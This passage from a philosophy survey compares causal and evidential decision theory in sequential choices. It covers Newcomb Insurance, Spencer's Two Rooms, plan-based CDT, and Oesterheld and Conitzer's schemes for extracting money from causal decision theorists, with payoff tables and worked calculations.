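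"Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory" finds only one natural way to extend CDT to a sequence of choices, but two ways to extend EDT. An EDT agent may treat either its next act or its whole future policy as evidence. The paper compares these extensions in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look inside the opaque box before it chooses. The agent starts with a credence of one half that the box is full, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

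| Policy | EDT, using the next act | EDT, using the whole policy | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Do not look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Do not look, take both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The top row shows how the two versions of EDT differ. Looking is not evidence about the contents, so an agent that uses only its next act as evidence thinks it equally likely to see a full box or an empty one. An agent that uses its whole policy as evidence reasons that, since it will take one box, it will probably see a full one. But it could not carry out this policy, because once it saw the million it would prefer to take both boxes. Both versions of EDT therefore recommend that the agent avoid looking and take one box.

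Under CDT, the agent's policy does not affect its credence that the box is full, because supposing an intervention on a present or future act gives it no information about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues prove that the probability of the next percept is the same whether the agent intervenes on only its next act or on every act its policy prescribes.

This result depends on using a causal diagram that has a variable for each act but none for the policy, so that intervening on a policy means intervening on one act after another. If a predictor could inspect the policy, the diagram would need a variable for the policy, with an arrow to the prediction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which sorts decision theories by the parts of a diagram they condition or intervene on, treats intervening on the act and intervening on the policy as different methods.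 The proof therefore does not show that the best acts always make up the best policy.

### Whether the agent's own acts are evidence

An agent's past acts may reveal something about the hidden state. The formula of Everitt and colleagues allows for this, because the probability of the next percept expands to

```
P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)
```

This sum runs over the hidden states s. The agent's credence in s depends on the history, including its own past acts, but not on the act it is now considering. The agent therefore treats its past acts as evidence about the hidden state and its present act as an intervention.

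One example concerns a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half of all agents have it. When handed a kitten, 80% of those with the parasite pet it, compared with 20% of those without. Petting the kitten has a utility of 1 and having the parasite has a utility of −10. A CDT agent evaluates both acts using a credence of one half that it has the parasite, so petting scores −4 and not petting scores −5. It therefore pets the kitten, after which its credence that it has the parasite rises to 0.8, because petting the kitten is now part of its history.

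This division seems sensible, but the recursive formula does not follow it. The agent calculates the value of later timesteps using the history h′, which already includes the act it is considering. The formula therefore treats that act as an intervention for the immediate payoff but as evidence for every later payoff. Suppose that the boxes in Newcomb's problem pay out one timestep after the choice, and that the agent cannot look inside. The formula then gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, as EDT does. A causal agent should not change its choice because the money arrives late. To avoid this, it must leave out the evidence from its present act throughout the calculation. It then values one box at $500,000 and both at $501,000, whenever the payment comes.

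Another approach is to treat past acts as interventions too. In the model of Halpern and colleagues, the agent is unsure which causal model of the world is true. After acting, it compares how probable the observed effects were under each model, given its intervention. It does not treat its choice of that intervention as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly describes causal planning as updating beliefs on percepts and not on actions. This keeps the agent's beliefs consistent with its earlier calculations, but it can also lead the agent to ignore useful evidence. For example, if someone has petted every kitten they met for a week, that is evidence that they have the parasite and a good reason to see a doctor.

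### When the best acts make up the best plan

Choosing act by act leads to the best policy when three conditions hold. The world responds only to the agent's acts, the agent updates its beliefs by conditionalisation, and its utilities stay the same. To conditionalise is to adopt, on learning something, the credences that one previously had conditional on it. Suppose that a policy begins with act a. Its expected utility at the start is

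```
U(policy) = Σ P(e | do(a)) × U(rest of the policy | a, e)
```

Here U(rest of the policy | a, e) is the expected total utility if the agent performs a, observes e and then follows the rest of the policy. In the harvest example, the expected utility of the policy "invest, then harvest only in a good season" has two terms, one for each season. If the agent changed what it would do in a bad season, only the bad-season term would change. So the best policy must make each term as large as possible, at least for observations that have some chance of occurring.

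An agent that chooses step by step does the same thing when it reaches each choice point. Its credences after a bad season are the ones it used for the bad-season term at the start, because it has conditionalised. It also ranks the remaining options as it did before, since its utilities are stable. It will therefore leave the crop, as planned. The same argument applies at every choice point, working back from the last to the first.

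The first condition ensures that the terms can be improved separately. If a predictor could read the policy and respond to it, changing the act the agent intends after one observation might make that observation less likely, or change the payoffs after another. The act that looks best once the agent has made the observation might then be part of a worse policy.

The condition also rules out hidden states that influence the agent's acts. Suppose the agent with the kitten can later buy a cure for 6, which would prevent the loss of 10 from the parasite. Before it acts, its credence that it has the parasite is one half, so the best plan under CDT is to pet the kitten and decline the cure. But if it afterwards treats petting the kitten as evidence, its credence rises to 0.8 and it buys the cure.

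Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, reach a related conclusion about dynamic consistency by a different argument. Their main theorem, which concerns single decisions, identifies the conditions under which we can represent someone's preferences among interventions as expected-utility maximisation with a causal model. They then discuss sequences. Suppose that a government prefers a 3% interest rate with a 20% tax to a 3% interest rate with a 25% tax. If it uses a causal model, it should still prefer the 20% tax after setting the interest rate, because setting two variables one after the other has the same result as setting them together. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves this last point for causal models without loops, and shows that if two interventions set the same variable, the later value replaces the earlier one. Halpern and Piermont caution that the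 consistency need not extend to more complex interventions, such as "if unemployment is high, cut the tax", where an earlier step may change whether unemployment is high.

Halpern and Piermont expect less consistency from models in the style of Lewis and Stalnaker, which interpret "if I were to do A" by looking at the nearest possible world in which the agent does A. Distance is measured from the world the agent is in, so the first act can change which worlds are nearest. The nearest world in which the agent performs both acts may therefore differ from the one it reaches by going to the nearest world for the first act and then, from there, to the nearest world for the second. An agent that evaluates the two acts together could then rank its options differently from one that evaluates them in turn, even if its utilities never change and nobody predicts what it will do. Halpern and Piermont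 leave a full treatment of both kinds of model to future work, so their comparison for sequences is an informed expectation that they have not proved.

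## When the best plan is not the sequence of best acts

The agent with the kitten planned to decline the cure but later bought it, because by then petting the kitten had become evidence about the parasite. The philosopher Arif Ahmed built a case with a similar structure around a predictor, and used it in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) to attack the standard argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

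### Newcomb Insurance

In the case Ahmed called Newcomb Insurance, the agent faces Newcomb's two boxes with smaller sums. The transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing, and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. After the agent has chosen, but before anyone opens the opaque box, it must bet on whether the forecast was accurate. A bet on "accurate" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "inaccurate" wins $75 or loses $25. The agent knows all this from the start and considers the predictor very reliable. Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, sets out the totals for the four plans:

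| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $100 + $25 = $125 | $0 − $75 = −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $100 − $25 = $75 | $0 + $75 = $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "accurate" | $100 − $75 = $25 | $0 + $25 = $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $100 + $75 = $175 | $0 − $25 = −$25 |

Taking one box and betting "inaccurate" pays $75 whatever the predictor did, which is why Ahmed speaks of insurance. That plan also beats taking both boxes and betting "accurate" by $50 in each column. Taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" beats taking one box and betting "accurate" by the same amount in each column. Both plans that include a bet on "accurate" are therefore dominated, and an agent that used CDT to choose a whole plan would choose neither.

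Now suppose the agent works backwards from the bet. It has already chosen its boxes, and it believes that the predictor is right with probability r, whichever choice people make. The expected value of betting "accurate" is

```
25r − 75(1 − r) = 100r − 75
```

A bet on "accurate" has positive expected value whenever r is above 0.75. If r is 0.9, that bet is worth $15 and a bet on "inaccurate" is worth −$15. CDT and EDT agree here, because the agent has already chosen boxes and both theories let the agent use that choice as evidence.

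A sophisticated agent foresees this bet when it chooses its boxes. Let p be its credence at that point that the predictor forecast one-boxing:

```
U(one box)    = 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75
U(both boxes) = 25
```

The agent takes one box if p is above one half and both boxes if p is below. In either case it then bets "accurate", so it follows a plan that it knew from the start was $50 worse than another.

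A naive agent does no better. If p is above one half, it plans to take both boxes and bet "inaccurate", but after taking both boxes it prefers to bet "accurate". Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds that the same plans dominate if the transparent box contains less than $50 instead of being empty.

### Could the agent have done better?

The dominance argument for two-boxing relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences, that you should not make a series of choices if you know in advance that some identifiable alternative series would leave you better off. An agent that follows CDT violates the principle for sequences in Newcomb Insurance. Ahmed concludes that defenders of CDT have no good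 reason to hold the principle for single acts either, and so cannot use it against one-boxers.

An EDT agent also violates the principle for sequences. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box and betting "accurate" has an expected return of $105 under EDT, the highest of the four plans, but another plan dominates it. As Neal notes, Ahmed acknowledges this. Ahmed wants to answer an objection to one-boxing, so he only needs to show that the objection applies to both theories.

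Schwarz replies that the two principles have different support. We accept the principle for single acts because an agent should make the most of its situation. But an agent choosing its boxes controls only which boxes it takes. It has to treat its later bet like another person's act, and the corresponding principle for groups is clearly false. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, neither prisoner alone can ensure that both stay silent.

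The numbers in the table confirm this. Suppose the opaque box is full and the agent follows the plan of taking one box and betting "accurate", for $125. It would get $75 if it changed only its bet, and $25 if it changed only its choice of boxes. Changing both would get it $175, but it can never change both at once. For the same reason, Schwarz denies that the agent should regret its first choice when it is time to bet. The agent may think, "If only I had taken both boxes, I could now bet 'inaccurate' and make $175," but if it had taken both boxes, it would still have bet "accurate".

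If the agent made both choices at once, it would control both, and its options would be the four plans. CDT would then rule out betting "accurate". Schwarz accepts that a pause between the choices reverses the bet, because the pause takes away the agent's control over one of them. This may seem odd, since the agent learns nothing during the pause except what it has just done.

Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, rejects CDT but defends it against this objection. In his variant, the transparent box holds $10, the opaque box holds either $50 or a debt of $50, and the bets are the same as before. The agent initially considers the $50 and the debt equally likely, and thinks the predictor is right 90% of the time. Spencer treats the agent's earlier and later selves as two players. Each cell gives the plan's expected value to the earlier self, then to the later self.

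| | Later self bets "accurate" | Later self bets "inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes one box | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Earlier self takes both boxes | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

The earlier self does better by taking both boxes and the later self does better by betting "accurate", whatever the other does. Together they lose $15 for certain, when they could have gained $25 for certain. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Spencer thinks both choices are rational.

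Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* gives a similar defence of CDT in another sequence of choices, which he calls an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Schwarz objects in *More troublesome sequential choices* that such a tragedy cannot arise among agents who all care only about the total good, and that an agent's successive selves all want the same total payoff. The two selves in Spencer's case also want the same money, but they disagree about how likely the debt is. The earlier self gives it a credence of 0.5, while the later self gives it 0.1 or 0.9, depending on which boxes it remembers taking.

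The earlier and later selves disagree only if the earlier self acts on the credences it had before it started to deliberate. On the versions of CDT in which an agent's credences change as it decides, an agent that has settled on one box is already confident that the box holds $50, and its later self will agree. Each act is then the best response to the other, and only changing both would improve the result. Schwarz's reply from control works on either view, so it is the more secure defence.

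Ahmed presses the objection further in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (2018), where he constructs sequences in which CDT leads to a guaranteed loss. He attributes the loss to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering. Someone watching the agent in Newcomb Insurance would see the same correlation between choice and forecast throughout, but the agent disregards that correlation when it chooses its boxes and then relies on it when it bets. Ahmed considers this a mistake about evidence. A defender of CDT would reply that the agent was still deciding about the boxes when it disregarded the correlation, and had already chosen by the time it bet.

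### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

Even with this reply, Schwarz finds the case puzzling. One might expect planning and acting to agree, since the agent's basic desires do not change, it updates by conditionalisation, and it knows that it will choose rationally at each stage. He calls a plan choosable if it would be a rational choice for an agent whose options were whole plans. A plan is implementable if, at each choice point, the agent could rationally do what the plan specifies. Dynamic consistency in its strictest form requires that a plan is choosable if and only if it is implementable.

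In Newcomb Insurance, taking one box and betting "accurate" is implementable, but no plan at all is choosable. An agent confident that it will take one box should expect the opaque box to be full, so it would prefer to take both boxes and bet "inaccurate". If it became confident of that plan, it should expect the box to be empty, and would prefer to take one box and bet "inaccurate". The only stable state is an even split between these two plans, provided that the predictor cannot foresee how the agent's indecision will end. (If it can, the stable state is an even split between the two plans that include a bet on "accurate".)

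So Newcomb Insurance contains no choosable plan that the agent could not carry out, but only because it contains no choosable plan. Schwarz therefore adds a coin. The agent may now toss it to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can foresee the choice to toss but not how the coin will land. This gives two more plans, whose payoffs are averages over heads and tails:

| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
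|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin, bet "accurate" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet "inaccurate" | $125 | $25 |

An agent that is sure it will toss the coin and bet "inaccurate" thinks each forecast equally likely and expects $75. Given those beliefs, no other plan scores higher, and this is the only choosable plan if the agent picks a whole plan in advance. But if the agent makes the choices one after the other, best-equilibrium CDT requires it to take one box and bet "accurate", because it then expects $125.

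The agent therefore expects more money if it cannot choose a whole plan. Schwarz explains that an agent with control over both choices cannot rationally intend to take one box, so the predictor is less likely to have filled the box for it. If we hold the contents of the box fixed, the extra control does no harm. With a full box, both plans have an expected payoff of $125. With an empty box, the coin plan has an expected payoff of $25 and the other plan loses $75. As in the original Newcomb's problem, the agent that gets more money was given better options.

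Schwarz then examines four principles that might connect plans with acts, in cases where the agent learns nothing between choices except what it has done:

| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| If a plan is choosable, it is implementable | Holds outside some unusual cases | Fails |
| If a plan is choosable, the rest of it remains choosable after the agent has carried out the first part | Holds | Fails |
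| If a plan maximises expected utility, so does each of its acts when the time comes | Fails | Fails |
| If a plan maximises expected utility for an agent confident of following it, so does each of its acts | Holds outside some unusual cases | Holds outside some unusual cases |

The coin case shows why best-equilibrium CDT violates the principle in the top row. Permissive CDT satisfies it in that case because tossing the coin is also ratifiable.

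The counterexample to the principle about the rest of a plan is the full version of Schwarz's button case, which has two buttons. If the predictor forecast that the agent would press only the first, pressing neither pays $15 and anything else pays $12. If it forecast anything else, pressing both pays $10 and anything else pays nothing. At the start, pressing both is the only ratifiable plan, so the agent must choose it. Pressing only the first is not ratifiable, because an agent sure of doing so would expect $12 and would prefer to press neither and get $15. But after the agent has pressed the first button, it can no longer press neither. It now faces the single-button choice described earlier, in which best-equilibrium CDT requires it not to press the second button, so it must abandon its plan to press both.

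Permissive CDT avoids this because supposing a different later act leaves the earlier acts as they were. If a plan is best for an agent confident of following it, the rest of the plan is still best after the agent has carried out the first part. This is the usual definition of dynamic consistency, and Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, adopt it as a plausible requirement of rationality. They do not require that a plan the agent rejected at first must stay rejected. For example, someone who cannot compare two careers may at first reject any plan that leads to a slightly worse version of the first career, but reasonably accept that version later, when the only alternative is the second career. Schwarz doubts that the usual definition is the one that matters. He sees no reason why an agent's attitude to a plan should stay the same halfway through if it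 would be irrational to carry out the plan at all.

The third principle in the table fails because a plan sometimes scores highest only while the agent expects not to follow it. Taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" looks best to an agent that expects to take one box. Once it has taken both boxes, it no longer believes the predictor expected it to take one, so the bet looks bad.

The remaining principle allows for this by applying only to agents that are confident they will follow the plan. It too has exceptions, and Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* describes one. An agent can go through a left-hand door to a box containing $7, or through a right-hand door to a black box and a white box, of which it may take one. A psychologist knows which of the two the agent would pick and has put $10 in it, leaving the other empty. The agent does not know which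 it would pick, so the plans "go right and take the black box" and "go right and take the white box" are each worth $5, while the plan of going left is worth $7. But the act of going right is worth almost $10, since the agent would then pick whichever box the psychologist had filled. An agent confident that it will go left therefore has the best plan, even though going left is not the best first act. Schwarz suggests admitting less specific plans, such as "go right", which would remove the exception.

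Gallow's example shows that splitting a choice in two can also change which box a CDT agent takes. The agent may take one of three boxes, A, B and C. If the predictor forecast A, it put $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If it forecast B, it put the $100 in C and the bill in A. If it forecast C, it put the $100 in A and the bill in B. The predictor is 80% reliable. When only two boxes are available, CDT requires B over A, C over B, and A over C, whatever the agent expects to do. Suppose the agent must first take or refuse A. It foresees that if it refuses, it will choose C over B, so it is in effect choosing between A and C, and it takes A. If it must first take or refuse B, it foresees that refusing would lead to A, so it takes B. The box it takes therefore depends on which box it is offered first. Gallow argues that this violates no good principle of rationality, because a later choice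 between two boxes need not be a genuine part of the original choice among three.

### Could anyone set up Newcomb Insurance?

Neal questions whether Newcomb Insurance is possible. He thinks people could run the ordinary Newcomb's problem with present-day methods. A predictor could sort participants by past behaviour and other characteristics, and would not need to be especially accurate for EDT and CDT to disagree. Newcomb Insurance needs a more accurate predictor, because betting "accurate" is a mistake unless the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. Ahmed writes that the predictor "neither knows nor cares" about the second stage. But Neal points out that a predictor that relies on other people's past choices must make sure those people also expected to place a bet, since expecting one would change what some of them did.

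The participants may also be hard to predict. Neal describes an agent that tries to choose a whole plan when the predictor is 80% accurate. As in Schwarz's analysis, leaning towards any plan makes another look better, so the agent never settles, though it would in the ordinary problem. The organisers could change the payoffs so that a less accurate predictor would suffice, but this might change people's choices again, and Neal thinks the process might end with a predictor no better than chance. He grants that the outcome is an empirical question and may differ between populations, but concludes that no ordinary method of prediction would work. The predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and he argues that CDT and EDT would then agree on a sensible choice, with no conflict between the plan and the acts.

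Neal's own analysis makes it less certain that the agent is unpredictable, since he finds that a sophisticated agent does settle on a choice. If it leans towards one box, it becomes more confident that the predictor forecast one-boxing, which strengthens its preference. A leaning towards both boxes strengthens itself in the same way. A predictor that knew the agent's initial leanings could therefore forecast its choice. Neal doubts that a careful thinker would let first impressions decide its choice like this.

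Even if he is right about Newcomb Insurance, the case of the kitten and the cure shows that the best plan can differ from the sequence of best acts when no predictor is involved.

### The Guaranteed Principle

Spencer's own argument against CDT uses a different sequence, which he calls Two Rooms.

```
Choose a room
├── Room 1: receive $35
└── Room 2: choose one
    ├── box A (contents unknown)
    ├── box B (contents unknown)
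    └── envelope ($40)
```

Room 2 contains a problem that Spencer and Ian Wells call the Frustrater. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between boxes A and B to thwart the agent. If it predicted the agent would take A, it put the $100 in B. If it predicted B, it put the $100 in A. If it predicted the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

Under CDT, the agent never takes the envelope. The boxes hold $100 between them, so their expected values always add up to $100, and at least one of them must be worth $50 or more. A CDT agent in Room 2 therefore takes a box, and the predictor has almost certainly left that box empty. The agent knows this about itself before it chooses a room. If the predictor is nearly perfect, entering Room 2 is worth about $0, so the agent takes the $35. A less accurate predictor need not change the decision. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.4 that the money is in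 A, 0.4 that it is in B and 0.2 that each box holds $50. Suppose also that whenever one box holds all the money, the agent has a 20% chance of picking it. Then

```
U(Room 2) = 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 26
```

Spencer objects that Room 2 contains a sure $40. According to his Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision in which it knows that some option would yield a given sum to one in which it knows that every option would yield less. He argues that adding options to a decision should never make a rational agent like it less, and that a sure $40 is better than a sure $35. The principle applies only to agents that are rational and expect to remain so, since someone who expects to choose badly has good reason to avoid temptation. Spencer accepts the CDT agent's choice of Room 1, given what it would do in Room 2, but faults what it would do there,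 because he thinks a rational agent never needs to protect itself from its own way of choosing.

The defence he accepts for Newcomb Insurance does not help here. If the agent thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, the plan of entering Room 2 and taking A is worth $50, as is the plan of entering and taking B, and the plan of entering and taking the envelope is worth $40. Both the earlier and the later self rank all three plans above the $35, so there is no prisoner's dilemma between them. Entering Room 2 is worth less than any of the plans that begin with it, whereas in Schwarz's example with the two doors, going right was worth more than either of the plans that began with it.

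On Schwarz's version of CDT, whether the conflict arises depends on what the predictor can foresee. No option in Room 2 is ratifiable, since an agent sure of taking the envelope would expect $50 from either box. So the agent should remain undecided between A and B. If the predictor cannot foresee which box the agent will end up taking, either box is worth $50 on average, and the agent should enter Room 2. If the predictor can foresee it, the agent will probably find its box empty, and Spencer's objection applies again.

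### Scoring whole plans

Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, traces the violation to the different ways causal decision theorists usually value present and future acts. A CDT agent treats its present act as an intervention, so when it is choosing a box, it does not count taking A as evidence that A is empty. But when it is choosing a room, it forecasts its later choice of box, and the forecast does count taking A as evidence that A is empty. The agent therefore values taking A at about $50 once it is in the room, but at almost nothing before it enters.

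Rothfus proposes a plan-based CDT that values present and future acts in the same way and satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms. Spencer had anticipated the idea. He wrote that if sequences of acts were options, a CDT agent would rank entering Room 2 and taking a box above the $35, and the conflict would disappear. But he denies that sequences are options, because an agent choosing a room can enter it or not, and cannot yet take a box. Schwarz's reply to Ahmed relies on the same point, so anyone who adopts plan-based CDT cannot use that reply to explain away Newcomb Insurance.

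In practice, an agent that enters Room 2 because it values the plan at $50, and then takes a box, will almost always leave with nothing. To satisfy a principle about guaranteed money, it gives up $35 and then declines the $40. Rothfus also shows that valuing present and future acts alike does not always satisfy the Guaranteed Principle, so the proposal removes one counterexample but does not answer the general objection.

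### Whether the problem is special to CDT

In Newcomb Insurance, an EDT agent would plan to take one box and bet "accurate", and would carry out this plan. But EDT agents do not always follow their plans. An EDT agent that treats its whole policy as evidence would want to look inside Newcomb's opaque box and then take only that box, but would not follow this policy once it saw the money.

Huttegger and Rothfus describe the general pattern, citing an earlier result by Rothfus. For example, suppose that an agent will receive either good or bad news and then act. One plan pays 10 after good news and 0 after bad. Another pays 11 after good news and 1 after bad, so it is better by 1 whatever the news. But suppose also that the agent's choice of plan is evidence about the news, so that the probability of good news is 90% given the first plan and 10% given the second. The expected value is then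 9 for the first plan and 2 for the second. An EDT agent prefers the first plan until the news arrives, and then wants to switch to the second whether the news is good or bad.

Whether EDT must evaluate plans in this way depends on what a plan is. The calculation treats "if the news is good, do this, and if it is bad, do that" as equivalent to a list of the ways things might turn out, and rates how welcome the whole list would be. Huttegger and Rothfus propose reading the plan's "if" as an ordinary indicative conditional, as in the philosopher Richard Bradley's extension of the theory behind EDT. They argue that this reading could let EDT avoid the inconsistency. Causal decision theorists cannot simply adopt the proposal, because it ranks plans by their value as news, and they deny that an agent should choose on that basis.

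Rothfus (2024), in *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*, gives a more general result. He shows that, given the epistemic assumptions behind the charges of dynamic inconsistency against CDT and EDT, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge. This weakens Ahmed's case for preferring EDT, because a conflict between a theory's plans and acts may come from something the theory shares with its rivals. A critic who still wants to use dynamic inconsistency against CDT could reject one of the postulates, but would then have to defend a theory that violates it. Rejecting the epistemic assumptions would not help, since the charge against CDT also relies on them.

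## Whether step-by-step causal choice can be exploited

An agent that follows CDT in Newcomb Insurance does worse than it could have, but it usually still makes a profit. Two-boxers in Newcomb's original problem also make a profit, of $1,000, and they would refuse to pay more than that to play. It would be more serious if a CDT agent would willingly hand over money it could have kept, because other people would then have a reason to seek out such agents and make them offers.

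### A seller who can predict the buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer of this kind. A seller has two boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no randomising device whose result she cannot foresee.

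If the buyer takes a box, it contains $3 only if the seller was wrong. His expected loss is therefore

```
1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25
```

Under EDT, he buys neither box. Under CDT, he uses his credences about what the seller has already predicted. Let p₁ be his credence that she predicted B1, p₂ his credence that she predicted B2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy nothing. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, and likewise for B2:

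```
P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂
P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁
Sum            = 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀
```

The two boxes' probabilities of containing money sum to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more. The buyer expects a net gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box. Refusing would gain him nothing, so he buys. Once he has paid, his choice is part of his evidence, and he agrees with the seller that the box is worth only 75 cents.

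The seller can profit even if her predictions are much less accurate. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). For example, a seller who is right 55% of the time could use $2.10. The buyer would expect to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, but would lose 5.5 cents on average.

### Paying to avoid a free choice

Causal decision theorists may not be troubled by this loss, because they already disagree with their opponents about how to calculate expected returns. They would find it harder to dismiss a Dutch book, which is a set of offers that an agent accepts one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. The seller might try to construct one by selling a box and then offering to cancel the sale for a small fee, since the buyer immediately regrets his purchase. But a buyer who foresaw this might not buy a box.

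Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a choice before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that, for $0.20, she will not make Tuesday's offer. She has not tried to predict his answer to this, and he cannot bind himself on Monday to a course of action on Tuesday. He knows that if he does not pay, he will buy a box on Tuesday, and that it will probably be empty:

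```
U(pay on Monday)    = −0.20
U(wait for Tuesday) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25
```

So he pays 20 cents to avoid an offer that he could have refused for nothing.

He values Tuesday's purchase differently on the two days, which is the inconsistency Rothfus identified in Two Rooms. On Monday he counts the purchase as evidence and gives the box he will buy a 25% chance of containing money. On Tuesday he treats the purchase as an intervention and gives one of the boxes at least a 50% chance, although the boxes have not changed and he has learned nothing new about them.

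For this reason, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the case worse than other changes of mind. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a brain scan. A CDT agent would pay before the scan to commit itself to taking one box, but afterwards it takes both, because the scan has ended its influence over the contents. Similarly, an EDT agent may give up its plan to take one box because it has seen the money. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain the change.

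However, only Tuesday's choice has to follow CDT for the scheme to work. An agent that followed EDT on Monday, and knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday, would also pay the 20 cents. The buyer's wife would pay it too if she shared his bank account and made Monday's decision for him. Monday's payment is a sensible precaution given what will happen on Tuesday, so a critic of CDT still has to show that buying a box on Tuesday is a mistake.

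### Paying to exchange a box

Gallow's extension of his three-box case also leads to a needless payment. The predictor forecasts which box the agent will end up with. As before, it puts $100 in the box after that one, in the order A, B, C, A, and a bill for $100 in the box before it. The agent picks a box and may then keep it or pay $60 to exchange it for the next.

In a comment on Schwarz's post about dynamic consistency, Gallow simplifies the case by assuming that the predictor is never wrong. Suppose the agent has picked A and has credence x that it will keep A. If the predictor expected it to keep A, then A is empty and B contains $100. If the predictor expected it to exchange A for B, then A contains $100 and B is empty.

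```
U(keep A)           = x × 0 + (1 − x) × (−100)    = 100x − 100
U(exchange A for B) = x × 100 + (1 − x) × 0 − 60  = 100x − 60
```

Exchanging is better by $40 whatever x is, so CDT requires the agent to pay. The same calculation applies if it picked B or C. The agent can foresee this but cannot avoid it, because it will pay at the second stage whatever it chooses first. It ends up with an empty box and has lost $60.

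The agent would have been $60 better off if it had picked B at the start and kept it, whatever the boxes contained. But keeping A would have cost it $100, because the predictor foresaw the exchange and so A contained the bill. The exchange therefore improved the agent's position at the time, and the $60 was wasted only compared with a plan that changes both choices.

The agent still pays if the predictor is only 80% reliable, because keeping A is worth 70x − 70 and exchanging it is worth 70x − 60. After paying, it has an 80% chance of an empty box, a 10% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of the bill, and it loses $60 on average. A CDT agent would also pay $60 to have B come up first instead of A, because the order determines which one it takes and it prefers B by more than $60.

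### Replies on behalf of CDT

The buyer could let his credences about his own act settle before he relies on the scores, as Joyce recommended in reply to Egan. He would still buy, because at least one of the boxes is worth $0.50 or more to him whatever his credences are. If they settle at an even split between the two boxes, each is worth exactly $0.50. In Gallow's exchange, too, paying scores higher than not paying at every credence.

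Requiring the buyer to choose a ratifiable act does not help him either, because none of his options is ratifiable. If he were sure of buying one box, he would prefer the other, and if he were sure of refusing, he would expect both to be full and so would prefer to buy one. On Schwarz's view he should therefore remain undecided, but he still loses if the seller can predict which box he will end up buying.

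Tossing a coin is more promising. If the seller cannot predict how it will land, a buyer who uses it to pick a box has an even chance of finding $3 and gains 50 cents on average. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that at least one box is always as good a choice as the coin by CDT's standards, so CDT never requires him to toss it. When the boxes tie, he may choose between them alphabetically and still comply with CDT. The seller could also try to prevent a tie by always putting an extra cent in B1.

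A version of CDT that allows only ratifiable acts would require him to toss the coin. The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will toss it, which leaves him no ratifiable option. (This may not make her any money from an ordinary CDT buyer, who might suspect that the boxes are empty and refuse to buy.) Or she can watch him and remove the money if he tosses the coin. Tossing it would then cause the boxes to be empty, so he picks a box without tossing the coin and loses on average.

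Some agents cannot make themselves unpredictable. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can work out what it will do. A defender of CDT could say that such a program does not really follow CDT, but Oesterheld and Conitzer find that reply unsatisfactory. People are also at least somewhat predictable, even when they have good reason not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program whose self-reported record showed 61% more wins than losses after about 2.2 million rounds.

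Schwarz considered randomising in his first response to Gallow. If the agent picks its first box at random and the predictor cannot foresee the result, the three forecasts are equally likely. The agent should then keep its box, since all three boxes are worth the same and exchanging costs $60. If the predictor can foresee the result, Schwarz agreed that the agent must pay to exchange. He also found a new difficulty. Before the agent learns which box it has picked, it seems to prefer keeping that box, yet it knows that it will prefer to exchange it, whichever box it is. Schwarz called the case "worrying" and left it unresolved.

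Another reply blames the predictor, as two-boxers do when they say they never had an opportunity to make more than $1,000 from Newcomb's boxes. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, compares this defence with Frankfurt cases from the free will debate. In these cases, someone acts on their own initiative, but a bystander would have made them do the same thing if they had been about to do something else. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the usual view that this person had no opportunity to do otherwise cannot use the defence for two-boxers.

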